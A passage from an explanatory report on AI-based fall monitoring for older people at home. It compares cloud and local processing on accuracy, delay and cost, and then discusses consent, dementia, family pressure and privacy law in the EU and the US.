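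No maker of home health monitors appears to have publicly documented using servers of this kind. A vendor could use Google Cloud's developer tools, which let an app verify a protected server before sending it a prompt, instead of building such a system from scratch. The vendor would have to run those checks on the hub, because its staff could read any clip that passed through its own ordinary server first.

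If Junca and Junca moved the model in their prototype into a trusted execution environment, the model provider could no longer read the clips. The vendor's server would still hold the full recording, so the vendor would also have to change what it stores.

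## Accuracy, delay and cost of home and cloud processing

A home monitor must detect when the woman is on the floor as well as keep her recordings private. Whether the recordings are analysed at home or in the cloud can also affect how many falls the system detects, how often false alarms wake her daughter, how soon the alarm comes after a fall and how much the system costs each day.

### How long people lie on the floor

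Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell a total of 265 times. In 143 of those falls, the person was alone and could not get up without help. The person was on the floor for less than five minutes in only 25 of these 143 falls, for an hour or more in 40, and for more than two hours in 26 of those 40.

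The person had a call alarm in 141 of the 143 falls but did not use it in 113 of them. One participant had put the pendant on the bedside table, lost balance while undressing and lay on the floor until the next morning. Another was wearing the pendant but was afraid of ending up in hospital. In the 28 falls where people used the alarm, at most two lay on the floor for an hour or more. This suggests that a prompt alarm works, although people who can press a button may also be in a better state to begin with.

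People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of spending an hour on the floor, with a plausible range of two to 31. People with dementia may also be unable to answer a speaker that asks "Are you okay?", so a monitor has to treat silence as a call for help. Long periods on the floor were associated with serious injuries and hospital admissions. But an injury can also keep someone on the floor, so the study cannot show how much harm a faster alarm would prevent.

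### A cloud model tested on staged falls

Junca and Junca ran the most detailed test of a cloud model for this purpose, sending thermal clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash as their prototype does. Their laboratory clips came from a public dataset in which six adults aged 27 to 37 acted out 15 kinds of fall in front of a 32 × 24 pixel sensor with no microphone. Junca and Junca located 438 falls by hand and extracted 563 short clips of other activity, such as walking, or lying on the floor and then getting up.

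Gemini recognised 97 of the 140 falls (69%) by the two people who were not involved in developing the prompt. Across all six people, it recognised 67% of falls, and it raised no false alarms in 499 recordings without a fall.

Those figures leave out falls from bed, which are important in a bedroom. Gemini recognised none of the 24 in the dataset. It also raised 12 false alarms in that part of the test, all when someone lay down on the bed. At such a low resolution, only a few rows of pixels separate the bed from the floor. With the bed falls included, Gemini recognised 279 of 438 falls, or 64%.

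The home test used a sharper thermal camera (160 × 120 pixels) with sound in one occupied bedroom for eight days. During 76 hours of ordinary life, the prototype sent 395 clips for review, and Gemini classified none as a fall. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. At a rate of 1.2 false alarms a day, a 76-hour test would have about a 2.5% chance of recording none.

There are two more reasons for caution about the count of zero false alarms. Junca and Junca excluded one afternoon because they remembered testing the alarm then, but they checked that afternoon only because Gemini had reported a fall. Counting it as ordinary life would give one false alarm in 80 hours, or 0.3 a day. Also, only 10% of frames over the eight days showed a warm body. An older person who spends most of the day in the room would give the model many more chances to be wrong.

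The founders and their colleagues also staged falls in the bedroom. Gemini recognised four of the nine visible falls and none of the 15 that ended behind the bed or below the frame. It did not report a fall in any of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor, including clips from a simulated wait of about 20 minutes. The prompt asks only whether someone collapsed, so if the model misses the collapse, the system has no later way to detect the fall. Junca and Junca recommend asking separately whether anyone is on the floor and for how long.

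Gemini can also review only the clips it receives. The gate produced a clip for 15 of the 17 hidden falls, so the other two never reached Gemini.

### The prompt, the microphone and the number of pixels

Many of the misses came from a prompt instruction to treat a person who goes out of view, for instance by dropping behind furniture, as not having fallen. The founders added it when the camera stood low behind a bed and an earlier prompt had led to reports of hidden falls and deliberate lie-downs. Gemini then applied the instruction to people lying at the edge of the picture. In 16 of its 20 misses at home, its own explanation described someone losing their balance or collapsing.

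| Version of the test | Laboratory falls recognised | Visible home falls (of 9) | Hidden home falls (of 15) | False alarms in ordinary home clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype's normal settings | 69% | 4 | 0 | 0 of 395 |
| Without the sentence | 83% | 9 | 13 | 0 of 73 |
| Without sound | No sound in dataset | 2 | 0 | Not tested |
| 16 × 12 pixels | 48% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
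| 8 × 6 pixels | 34% | 0 | 1 | 0 of 73 |

Without the sentence, Gemini found every visible fall but also reported both deliberate lie-downs as falls. The evidence on false alarms is weaker for this version, because the 73 sampled clips represent about 14 hours. Even if the true rate were six false alarms a day, there would be about a 3% chance of seeing none in that time.

A family that does not want a microphone in the bedroom may have to accept more missed falls. Using the earlier prompt, Gemini recognised 10 of the 15 hidden falls with sound and five without it. The noise of the impact provided much of the evidence for these falls, which the camera could not see. A very coarse thermal sensor also reduces accuracy, because a person at 8 × 6 pixels is only a few warm blocks. Real sensors of that kind would probably do worse than 34%, because Junca and Junca simulated them by averaging the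 pixels of better ones.

The model version affected fall detection about as much as the wording of the request. With the same request, newer versions recognised fewer of the laboratory falls. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 86%, 3.7 Flash 80% and 3.8 Flash 69%. None raised a false alarm in the laboratory recordings on which they were compared. A vendor that automatically switches to the latest version could therefore suddenly start missing more falls without changing its own software.

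Even the same version did not always give the same answer to the same request. When Junca and Junca sent 1,001 laboratory requests twice, the classification changed in 41 cases, almost all of them falls. Raising the alarm if either answer reported a fall would have increased sensitivity from 67% to 72% but doubled the price.

### False alarms from two small detectors

Junca and Junca compared Gemini with two conventional detectors simple enough to run on a hub. One is a rule that reports a fall when the top of the warm shape drops quickly and stays down. The other is a set of decision trees that uses 23 measurements of the shape, such as its height and width. The founders set up both detectors using the laboratory recordings.

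| Detector | Laboratory falls recognised | Visible home falls (of 9) | False alarms per day at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 4 | 0 |
| Decision trees | 100% | 6 | 14.2 |
| Descent rule | 94% | 7 | 23.9 |

The cloud model did better in this test, but the test did not isolate the effect of where the data was processed. The small detectors were trained on acted falls in a single laboratory, with no examples of ordinary life in a bedroom. At home they also received only 32 × 24 pixels and no sound, while Gemini received the full picture and the sound. Resolution is probably not the main explanation, because Gemini 3.7 Flash recognised seven of the nine visible falls at 32 × 24 pixels and raised one false alarm in 73 clips. Nobody has tested whether a few weeks of training on data from the same bedroom would have made the small detectors usable.

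The home result also needs independent confirmation. It comes from one room, the people who fell were much younger than the intended users, and the camera had most of the floor in view on only one day. Senecta, the company of Junca and Junca, develops the monitoring service and paid for the study. Junca and Junca published their laboratory clips, prompts and answers, so outsiders can check the 69% figure, but they did not release the home recordings needed to check the zero.

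A home monitor needs a very low false-alarm rate because almost all the clips it reviews show ordinary life. At 395 clips in 76 hours, the prototype would review about 125 clips a day, or 875 a week. To limit false alarms to one a week, a model can misclassify only one in 875 clips without a fall. Its specificity, the share of such clips it classifies correctly, must therefore be about 99.9%. A laboratory test with a few hundred such clips is too small to establish a specificity that high.

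### Open models that could run at home

No test appears to have run a current cloud model and a current model that fits on a home device on the same clips of falls, as a fair comparison would require. The closest evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and run.

*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five cloud models with VILA-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on the same 1,203 home camera clips from YouTube. The clips covered subjects such as pets, burglars, babies and older people, but few concerned falls. The team asked each model whether each clip showed something abnormal. When the prompt contained only this question, VILA classified every clip as normal, while the cloud models were right 57% to 71% of the time. When the prompt also defined an anomaly and asked for an explanation first, VILA was right 68.4% of the time and the cloud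 models 68.8% to 74.1%.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the remaining gap of up to six points is weak evidence about today's models. It still suggests that a vendor should test its prompt carefully before concluding that an open model is too weak. Some of the team worked at Wyze, the camera maker whose servers once mixed up customers' thumbnails.

*OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and covers falls, but leaves out cloud models. It tested open models and VideoMAE, a much smaller video network trained for the task, on web videos of real accidents. It scored falling separately from being on the floor afterwards. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

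| Model | Parameters | Falling | On the floor after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, trained on synthetic videos | 87 million | 64.2 | 42.3 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 2 billion | 64.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4 billion | 68.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | 67.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with definitions of the labels | 8 billion | 65.4 | 45.2 |

A model with 87 million parameters detected falls almost as well as one with 8 billion. The smaller model needs a fraction of the memory and computing power, which makes local processing more practical. Recognising someone who was already on the floor was harder. The open models mostly classified the person as "lying", as if they had lain down by choice, so a monitor in a bedroom might not raise an alarm.

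Schneider and colleagues conclude that only training for the task closes this gap. That may be wrong, because in their own tests Qwen's score for people on the floor rose to 45.2, slightly better than the trained network's, when the prompt explained what each label meant. The team tried out these prompts on the accident videos themselves, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

Neither approach is close to the specificity a home needs. The two main 8-billion-parameter models in the study, Qwen and InternVL, correctly classified about 80% of the accident clips without a fall. At 125 clips a day, that would mean 25 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because the accident videos contain far more jumping and stumbling than bedroom footage would. On the synthetic videos, the models' specificity was 96% to 97%, which would still mean about four false alarms a day.

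A detector also has to work in rooms that were not in its training data. Schneider and colleagues trained VideoMAE on Le2i, a single set of staged falls, and it scored 100 on new clips from that set but 58.8 on real accidents. Ryu and Jung (2026), in *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, tried to reduce this problem by training on eight datasets and testing on a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had served as the test set. They measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen fall higher than a randomly chosen clip without one, a measure on which guessing would give 0.5.

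InternVL3.5-8B reached 0.939 without training on falls and 0.962 with it. VideoMAE, a small network, again came close at 0.949. A model that received only the positions of people's joints reached 0.802. Its pose software found no usable body in 29% of frames, a weakness that the Kria detector shares. Joint positions hide a person's face and clothes, but they can also be missing during the fall itself.

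A hub could in principle improve using recordings from its own home, without sending them anywhere. With five falls and five other clips from the new setting, the joint-position model improved to 0.832, while InternVL, which had started out better, dropped to 0.954. Ordinary clips are easy to collect in a bedroom, but a family is unlikely to want to wait for five real falls.

Fitting a model onto a cheap device can lower its accuracy further. Aziz, Kaçmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, warn that limited memory and heavy compression may reduce a local model's sensitivity. Compression lowered the accuracy of the Kria detector's fall classifier, so a vendor has to test the compressed model on the home device, not just the full model on a laboratory server.

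### How long the alarm takes

The delay between a fall and an alarm is a sum:

delay = recording after the trigger + upload + queue + inference + alert.

In the prototype, recording normally continues for 15 seconds after the trigger. The request to Gemini then took a median of 21.3 seconds for home clips. This includes sending the clip to Google, waiting, and inference, which is the time the model needs to process the clip. The sensor streams to the vendor's server all the time, so little remains to upload from the home when the recording ends.

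| Situation | Recording | Request to Gemini | Time until the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 15 s | 21.3 s | About 36 s |
| Slowest tenth begins at | 15 s | 74.1 s | About 89 s |
| During a slowdown | 15 s | 50 to 170 s | 65 to 185 s, or no answer |

If the person keeps moving, the clip may grow to 30 seconds, which adds 12 seconds to each of these times. A hub that began uploading only after the recording ended would add a few more seconds, because a 4.5 MB clip takes 3.6 seconds to upload at 10 megabits a second.

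While Junca and Junca were running their tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash slowed from about nine seconds per request to between 50 and 170, and many requests received no answer. The older 3.7 Flash continued to respond within three to ten seconds. A vendor could switch to the older model during a slowdown, but it would need to test both, because they recognise different shares of falls. The slow period may also have raised the study's median review time, since Junca and Junca used eight seconds as the normal time when they replayed their recordings.

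A small local detector avoids the queue. The bathroom radar system, for example, could raise an alarm within a few seconds of a fall.

How much those seconds are worth depends on what happens when the system misses a fall. Let s be the sensitivity, d the delay in seconds, and L the time the person lies on the floor if no alarm comes. The average time before anyone knows about the fall is

T = s·d + (1 − s)·L.

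If L is one hour, the prototype's 69% sensitivity and 36-second delay give a T of about 19 minutes. Removing the delay would shorten T by only 25 seconds. Raising the sensitivity to 83%, which the founders did in the laboratory by removing one sentence from the prompt, would shorten it by more than eight minutes. Speed matters more if the woman's heart has stopped or she is bleeding heavily. For someone who simply cannot get up, a vendor should accept a slower model if it detects noticeably more falls.

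The wait required by the alarm rule can also be longer than the analysis. The ceiling radar in Beijing waits 150 seconds before raising an alarm, and on most nights a cloud model could return its result in that time.

### When the connection fails

An internet outage is a more serious problem for a cloud system than a slow reply. Aziz and colleagues point out that a disconnected medical sensor can suppress an alarm. If the prototype's bedroom unit lost its connection to Google's model, nobody would get a result for the clip until the connection returned. A connection that works 99.5% of the time is still down for about 44 hours a year.

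When the connection is down, a hub with its own model can still detect falls and ask the woman through the speaker whether she is all right. To ring her daughter, it also needs a mobile link or a telephone line. With either design, the vendor's server can warn the daughter when a hub has stopped reporting, though she would not know whether her mother had fallen.

Power cuts affect both home and cloud processing unless the equipment has a battery. One participant in the study by Fleming and Brayne pressed his alarm pendant after a fall and got no response because of a power cut the day before. He managed to climb into an armchair and waited a couple of hours until his carer came.

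### What a day of cloud analysis costs

The prototype's overall average of 9.8 clips an hour, or 235 a day, includes the hours when its founders were staging falls and testing the alarm. In ordinary life it produced far fewer:

- 395 clips in 76 hours is about 125 clips a day.
- At 18 seconds each, they add up to about 37 minutes of recording.
- At $0.0091 each, Gemini's review costs about $1.14 a day, or $415 a year.

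At this lower rate, a model provider that keeps clips for 30 days would hold about 3,750 from one bedroom instead of 7,000.

Most of the savings come from the gate. Without it, the vendor would have to send all 24 hours as 4,800 clips, at a cost of almost $44 a day. A stricter gate would save more and send fewer clips of the woman to Google. If the decision trees ran on the hub and passed on only the clips they flagged, Gemini would receive about 14 clips a day, at a cost of 13 cents. The system would then miss every fall that the trees missed, and nobody has tested the trees and Gemini together.

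The $1.14 covers only the model. The vendor also pays for its own servers and for the people who respond to alarms, whose time can easily cost more than the model. If a call-centre worker needed two minutes for each of the decision trees' 14 false alarms, one household would take 28 minutes of staff time every day. A local detector that is often wrong can therefore be the more expensive choice, even if it costs nothing to run.

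### What a device at home can run

Memory is the first limit on a home device. Each model parameter takes up two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, or half a byte if a developer compresses it to 4 bits.

| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 87 million parameters | 0.17 GB | 0.04 GB |
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |

A Raspberry Pi with 8 GB of memory could hold a compressed model with 8 billion parameters but would struggle to run it quickly. The video and the model's intermediate results also need memory. Schneider and colleagues consider models of that size too demanding for small devices or real-time monitoring, and these models recognise falls no better than the small network.

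Measurements of language models on small devices support this. In *LM-METER*, Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran three versions of Qwen, each with only half a billion parameters, on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone. The models wrote 17 to 23 tokens a second, so a 100-word description would take roughly six to eight seconds. These models read only text. A home clip from the prototype corresponds to almost 11,000 tokens of input, which a device would have to process before writing anything.

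A more powerful computer makes larger models practical. According to *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 4, which can interpret images, runs on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers. Such a computer would have plenty of time to process 125 clips a day, an average of one every eleven and a half minutes. Detecting a fall promptly, however, depends on how long a single clip takes to process, and no one has published that time for Gemma 4 on thermal or bedroom video.

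Whether local hardware saves money depends on its price and how many rooms it serves. If a family pays an extra $100 for a device that can run a small detector, avoiding the cloud fee would recover that amount in about three months. A $1,500 computer that draws 60 watts on average would use about 24 cents of electricity a day at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would take more than four and a half years to pay for itself if it served one bedroom, or about 16 months if it analysed three rooms with the same number of clips each.

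### Summaries of days and months

Delay hardly matters for a summary that a relative or doctor reads the next morning. The slowest model in the phone test could generate almost 500,000 tokens in eight hours overnight, far more than a daily summary needs. It is less certain that a small model can summarize the day accurately enough.

*Enabling Local Language Models for IoT Monitoring Description via Distributed Low-Cost Hardware* (Gaitán-Guerrero, López and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on four Raspberry Pi 4 computers and uses motion, door, temperature and humidity sensors, with no camera or microphone. Each computer runs TinyLLaMA, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, on part of the day's events. The model receives lines such as the time a bathroom door closed and has to infer whether the person was sleeping, waking up, going to bed, cooking or showering. One computer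 then combines the partial summaries.

The model kept a computer's processor at full load for most of a request. Its answers got worse as the list of activities grew, and it could miss a shower if the humidity rose but the door sensor registered nothing. It was better at combining short summaries than at interpreting a long list of events, so it makes sense to summarize the day in parts. Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues judged the results by hand, gave no accuracy figure, and did not send the same events to a cloud model. Their study therefore shows that local summaries are possible, but not how much quality a family loses by choosing them over cloud summaries.

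Small models are improving, though with some loss of speed. In the phone test, the third Qwen version solved 42% of school mathematics problems, up from 17% for the first, but wrote about a quarter more slowly. Because it still fails more than half of these problems, it should not be used to count bathroom visits. Ordinary software on the hub can count them reliably, and the model can be used only to put the results into words.

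Summarising the day's clips in the cloud is cheap when they have already been described in text, which needs far fewer tokens than video. If a model had written 100 words about each of the day's 125 clips, summarising those descriptions would cost roughly one or two cents at the rate Junca and Junca paid. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to produce the summaries at home, and the main reason is privacy.

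A larger model may write a more coherent summary of a month's activity, but it cannot recover events the sensors missed, such as the dog walks in the study by Li and colleagues.

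## Consent and legal duties under each design

If the main reason to analyse data at home is privacy, the design should depend on what the person being monitored accepts. Researchers have mostly asked older people about the sensor, the room and who sees the data, and much less about where it is processed.

### What older people say they accept

*Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults’ Acceptance* (Tham, Brady and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 studies of camera-based systems for people aged 60 and over living at home. In several, people who would accept motion sensors or microphones refused cameras. The review also cites a study in which monitored people covered the lenses, hid behind furniture and walked backwards to keep their faces out of view.

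Igarashi and Nihei (2023), in *Survey on the Acceptance of Ambient Sensors*, surveyed 400 people in Japan aged 65 and over online. Of ten sensor types, microphones met the most resistance, averaging 4.83, slightly more than cameras. Gas and smoke detectors met the least, at 2.87. On this scale, 4 was neutral and 5 meant slight resistance, so the typical respondent was reluctant about microphones but not firmly opposed.

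People may refuse home monitoring even when it uses no cameras or microphones. *The SERENADE project* (2025), an Italian study of cognitive decline, used neither, and only 30% of the people invited took part. Some of those invited did not want guests to see that they were being monitored.

People become more willing to accept monitoring when they feel they need help. In one study that Tham and colleagues reviewed, 95.5% of older people thought a camera system would be useful later in life, 25.3% thought it useful now, and 15.5% were willing to use one now. In another, people preferred sensors without cameras until researchers asked them to imagine a fall, after which they preferred cameras. Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, found a similar shift in how 112 Americans aged 50 and over viewed sensors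 that take no pictures. The odds of accepting several sensors in the bedroom were 3.66 times as high when people thought about being ill as when they thought about being healthy.

People can also approve of a system without wanting to use it. *Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies* describes a Canadian study in which 25 older people who had fallen before watched a six-minute video about a camera that detects falls. Of these, 96% were at least partly favourable, but only 48% said they would use it.

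Price may matter more to consumers than the type of sensor. In *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults*, Jagemann, Baudisch and colleagues (2026) had 300 people choose repeatedly between three imaginary systems and no system. Price accounted for about 42% of the influence on their choices, the detection rate for 19% and the type of sensor for 10%. However, the wide price range, from €70 a year to a single payment of €5,000, makes price count for more. The sample also included nobody over 69.

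In Jagemann and colleagues' average scores, the €70 subscription was worth 76.6 points, more than the 59.6 points for choosing nothing, even before adding anything for a good detection rate. This casts doubt on their conclusion that even the best design would not overcome most people's reluctance, which they based on the 68% who gave a positive score to choosing nothing.

### Silhouettes and promises of local processing

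Hiding a person's appearance makes cameras more acceptable to many people. Wang and Lin (2023) surveyed 50 healthy older adults for *Exploring Older Adults’ Willingness to Install Home Surveil-Lance Systems in Taiwan*. All 34 who had no camera gave privacy as a reason, yet 41 of the 50 said they would install one that protected their privacy. Thirty-four of those 41 liked the idea of replacing their body with a flat cartoon figure, and only five liked blurring. The sample was small and the question was hypothetical.

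*I had eyes on me to help me* reports interviews with people who have mild cognitive impairment. Many had worried about being seen undressed but were quickly reassured when they learned that the device showed only silhouettes. Most had no concerns about how the system collected their data. The study separates physical privacy, which concerns who sees the body, from informational privacy, which concerns who gets the data. Silhouettes protect physical privacy much more than informational privacy, since software can identify people by their outlines.

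Most of the patients interviewed for *Needs of Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Immunotherapy* rejected video, even at a greatly reduced resolution, but found pressure sensors at the bed acceptable.

None of these studies tested whether promising local processing changes people's answers. Jagemann and colleagues asked who should process the data, and about 62% preferred AI to relatives or a care service, but they did not specify whether the AI ran in the home. Wang and Lin mention cameras that analyse the scene locally and report only emergencies, but they asked people to choose only between picture filters.

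Some indirect evidence suggests that such a promise could help. Tham and colleagues found that people were more accepting when they could control the recording and knew that only authorised people would receive it. But the promise works only if people believe it. *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) found that owners' assumptions about privacy protection depended on their trust in the manufacturer, and eufy's customers had reason to regret trusting the company. A simple, direct test would be to describe the same camera to two groups, with processing on a hub for one and on a company server for the other.

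### Who may see the same clip

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why someone might accept one viewer and refuse another. Nissenbaum defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the setting it came from. Judging a flow means asking who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient who tells a nurse about incontinence has not agreed that her neighbours may know.

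In the 2 a.m. example, the hub sends the same 18-second recording of the woman each time, and only the recipient and the terms differ.

| Recipient | Use that probably fits the setting | Use that probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Checking whether her mother needs an ambulance | Keeping the clip to argue for a care home |
| Care agency | Sending someone to help her up | Checking how quickly its worker tidied the bedroom |
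| Model provider | Classifying the clip and deleting it | Training a model on it or showing it to reviewers |

Local processing prevents only the case in the third row. In the first two, the recipient may be entitled to the clip but not to every use of it.

A vendor should not assume that a monitored person would rather share data with a daughter than with a professional. In the study by Schoenfeld and colleagues, 81% of participants would regularly share sensor data with family and 80% with healthcare providers. But Tham and colleagues found that some older people wanted to give access to professionals and not to their families. In two studies, people feared that relatives would use the information to move them into a care home early.

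Software can make some of these distinctions. *I Don't Want to Become a Number* (Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues, 2024) describes a video system that can blur people, pixelate them, replace them with avatars or remove them from the picture. The system draws on an earlier framework in which the person being monitored chooses the protection according to who is watching, the room, the activity, the degree of nudity and whether there is an emergency. The daughter might see an avatar on an ordinary evening and the real picture after a fall. *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (2026) explores using generative AI to turn a parent's daily activity into abstract sketches for adult children. If a cloud model draws the sketches, though, the provider still receives the activity data that the daughter does not see.

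The theory is less useful where no norm exists yet. Few people have a settled expectation of what a model provider may do with a clip recorded in a bedroom, and a bad practice can seem normal once it is common. The theory also cannot resolve a disagreement between a mother and daughter about what is appropriate.

### Dementia and consent given by relatives

A resident may understand a camera when the family installs it but have forgotten about it a year later. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that consent is rarely a one-time event, because cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit.

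*My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises an article by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi's audio system. The system picks up coughs, toilet flushes and parts of private conversations. Blum asked for his father's consent, but he questions whether a man of that age can understand what he is agreeing to. An LLM's unpredictable inferences make this harder to understand at any age.

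Age alone is a poor reason to let a relative decide about monitoring. *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree* (Berridge, 2019) reports interviews with 18 older women and 10 of their adult children about location tracking, home sensors and web cameras. The children liked every technology more than their mothers did. They also underestimated their mothers' ability to understand the technology and the importance of involving them fully. According to *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020), adult children in one study typically thought they could persuade their mothers to agree.

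People who worry about their memory want control too. Berridge, Porwal and colleagues surveyed 825 Americans for *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, including 496 who were over 64 and 201 who were concerned about memory loss. Most respondents rated each of five options for controlling care technologies as very or extremely important. Systems on the market often lack such options.

A person in the early stages of dementia can still set rules for later, such as no camera in the bathroom and no clips sent to a particular son. If someone who can no longer follow an explanation keeps covering the lens or becomes distressed near it, her family should treat that as a refusal and try a bed sensor or more visits instead.

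Seven US states had rules on family cameras in nursing homes by 2020, but according to *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, most of these did not address disagreements between a resident and a family representative. In a private home, a relative's authority depends on national or state rules about guardianship and powers of attorney, not on whether the relative pays for the hub.

### Care workers and visitors

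A visitor can object to the camera or leave, but a care worker who does either may lose her job, so her agreement is weak evidence that she consents. The lung cancer patients feared that ambient monitoring would intrude on the rights of relatives and guests, and many wanted to be able to switch it off.

A pause button helps a visiting friend more than it helps a worker, who may fear that pausing will look suspicious. The hub could instead switch automatically to fall detection without recording whenever a second person enters the room. That would reduce the resident's protection against abuse by a carer, so the resident should decide whether to use this setting.

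### Independence, or a substitute for care

Supporters of monitoring argue that it lets people stay at home who would otherwise have to leave. George Demiris, who leads a research programme on AI and ageing at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American (*How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform care for people with dementia*) that technology has a lot of potential to promote independence as people decline. *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* (Congdon, 2026) describes a Canadian system that might help people stay at home and make existing health services go further. Some residents agree with supporters, and one told researchers, "If I fell at night, someone would know." Others thought a home with cameras was more private than a care home, where other residents constantly come and go.

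Critics reply that monitoring can reduce people's freedom and company. Berridge and colleagues cite an ethnography of people with dementia and their carers in which sensors and fall detectors led carers to restrict movement, remove privileges and visit less. *Inclusion of Older Adults in the Research and Design of Digital Technology* says that technology can keep people with dementia at home, but warns that it can also leave them living under supervision there, particularly when they cannot turn off the cameras.

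Which side is right depends largely on what would happen without the monitor. If the woman would otherwise have to move, a camera may widen her choices. If her daughter would otherwise visit twice a week, or the agency would send someone at night, the camera may be replacing care she would have preferred.

Many older people say they would give up privacy to avoid a care home, which is a reasonable trade. But if their family presents these as the only two options, their agreement is weak evidence that they accept the camera itself. Among the 16 people in Wang and Lin's survey who already had a camera, nine gave their family's expectations as a reason. The family should first find out whether a pendant alarm, a radar sensor or a neighbour with a key would also let the person stay at home. Local processing makes the monitor less intrusive but does not reduce pressure from the family.

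### Health data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal something about a person's health. A record of a fall or of four bathroom trips a night can qualify, even without a diagnosis. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts also count as sensitive.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. For a monitor sold to families, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which the person being monitored must be able to withdraw as easily as they gave it. Another exception allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's vital interests when they are physically or legally unable to consent. It would fit sending paramedics a clip of an unconscious person much better than months of recording.

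The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". If the woman or her daughter runs a hub that sends nothing to any company, this exemption probably covers them. It is less clear whether it covers a family's recordings of a care worker they employ. It does not cover a camera that also films the street, as the EU's Court of Justice decided in a 2014 case about a Czech homeowner. A care agency cannot use this exemption.

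Nor does the exemption pass to the companies behind the product. The GDPR's introductory text specifies that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. A controller decides why and how to process data, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf. Who has which role depends on what each company actually does:

- If a vendor sells cloud monitoring to a family, the vendor is normally the controller and the model provider its processor.
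- If a care agency orders the service for its clients, the agency is normally the controller. The vendor is then its processor, and the model provider works under the vendor.
- If the model provider uses clips for purposes of its own, such as training, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

The controller needs a binding contract with its processor, and the processor may bring in another company only with the controller's authorisation. A cloud vendor with many customers must usually also assess the risks before it starts, protect data that leave the EU, and report serious breaches to a regulator within 72 hours.

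A company that sells a hub and never receives or controls any data is normally neither a controller nor a processor under the GDPR. But the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that an organisation can share responsibility as a controller without having access to the data. A vendor that keeps deciding through updates what its hubs collect, and for what purpose, might therefore still share that responsibility. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to its definition of personal data, so vendors should check the wording in force.

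### Health data in the United States

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies based on who holds the data, not how sensitive the data are. It covers health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and healthcare providers that send transactions such as insurance claims electronically. It also covers their "business associates", the companies that handle patients' data for them.

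If a daughter buys a camera in a shop to monitor her mother, HIPAA does not apply to the vendor. If a hospital supplies the same camera to monitor a patient and the vendor handles the data for the hospital, the vendor is a business associate, as is any model provider that receives the clips. Each needs a business associate contract. If the daughter emails a clip from her own camera to her mother's doctor, HIPAA protects the doctor's copy but not the daughter's or the vendor's. HIPAA also may not cover a home care agency that offers only non-medical help and takes private payment.

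Under the US health department's guidance on cloud computing, a company that stores only encrypted patient data and has no key is still a business associate. An operator that cannot read the data on its servers would therefore probably still need a HIPAA contract.

Where HIPAA does not apply, the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices, as it did with Ring. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule may also require a vendor to tell customers about an unauthorised disclosure.

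Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers many of the consumer products that HIPAA leaves out. Its definition of health data includes bodily functions, biometric data and health facts that an algorithm infers from other information. A company may collect such data only with the person's consent, or as far as necessary to provide a product that person has requested. If a daughter orders the monitor for her mother, the mother may not count as having requested it, so the vendor should get the mother's own consent. Sharing the data with a third party requires separate consent, but passing it to a processor under contract does not. People can demand that a company delete their data, and the company must pass the demand on to anyone it gave the data to.

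The Act protects visitors as well as customers, but it excludes people acting in an employment context, which probably leaves out the care worker. It defines collecting to include inferring and deriving data, but does not specify whether a vendor "collects" data that its software derives on a customer's hub and never sends.

### Recording conversations

US recording laws apply to sound whether or not it concerns health. Federal law generally allows recording a conversation if one participant agrees. About a dozen states, including California and Washington, generally require every participant's agreement when the conversation is private. In those states, the woman's consent does not cover her care worker. Even under the federal rule, her consent does not cover a conversation between two visitors in her bedroom while she is in the kitchen, because she is not part of it.

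Wiretap laws may still apply when sound is processed locally. The federal law covers the "acquisition" of a conversation's contents by a device, even if nobody stores them, and California's law covers eavesdropping as well as recording. It is much easier to argue that these laws don't cover a detector that recognises only thuds and overwrites the sound within a second than a hub that transcribes speech. Silent video generally falls outside these laws, though other laws restrict filming people undressed.

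### Which duties local processing removes

The table compares a hub that sends the vendor nothing with a service that analyses clips in the cloud.

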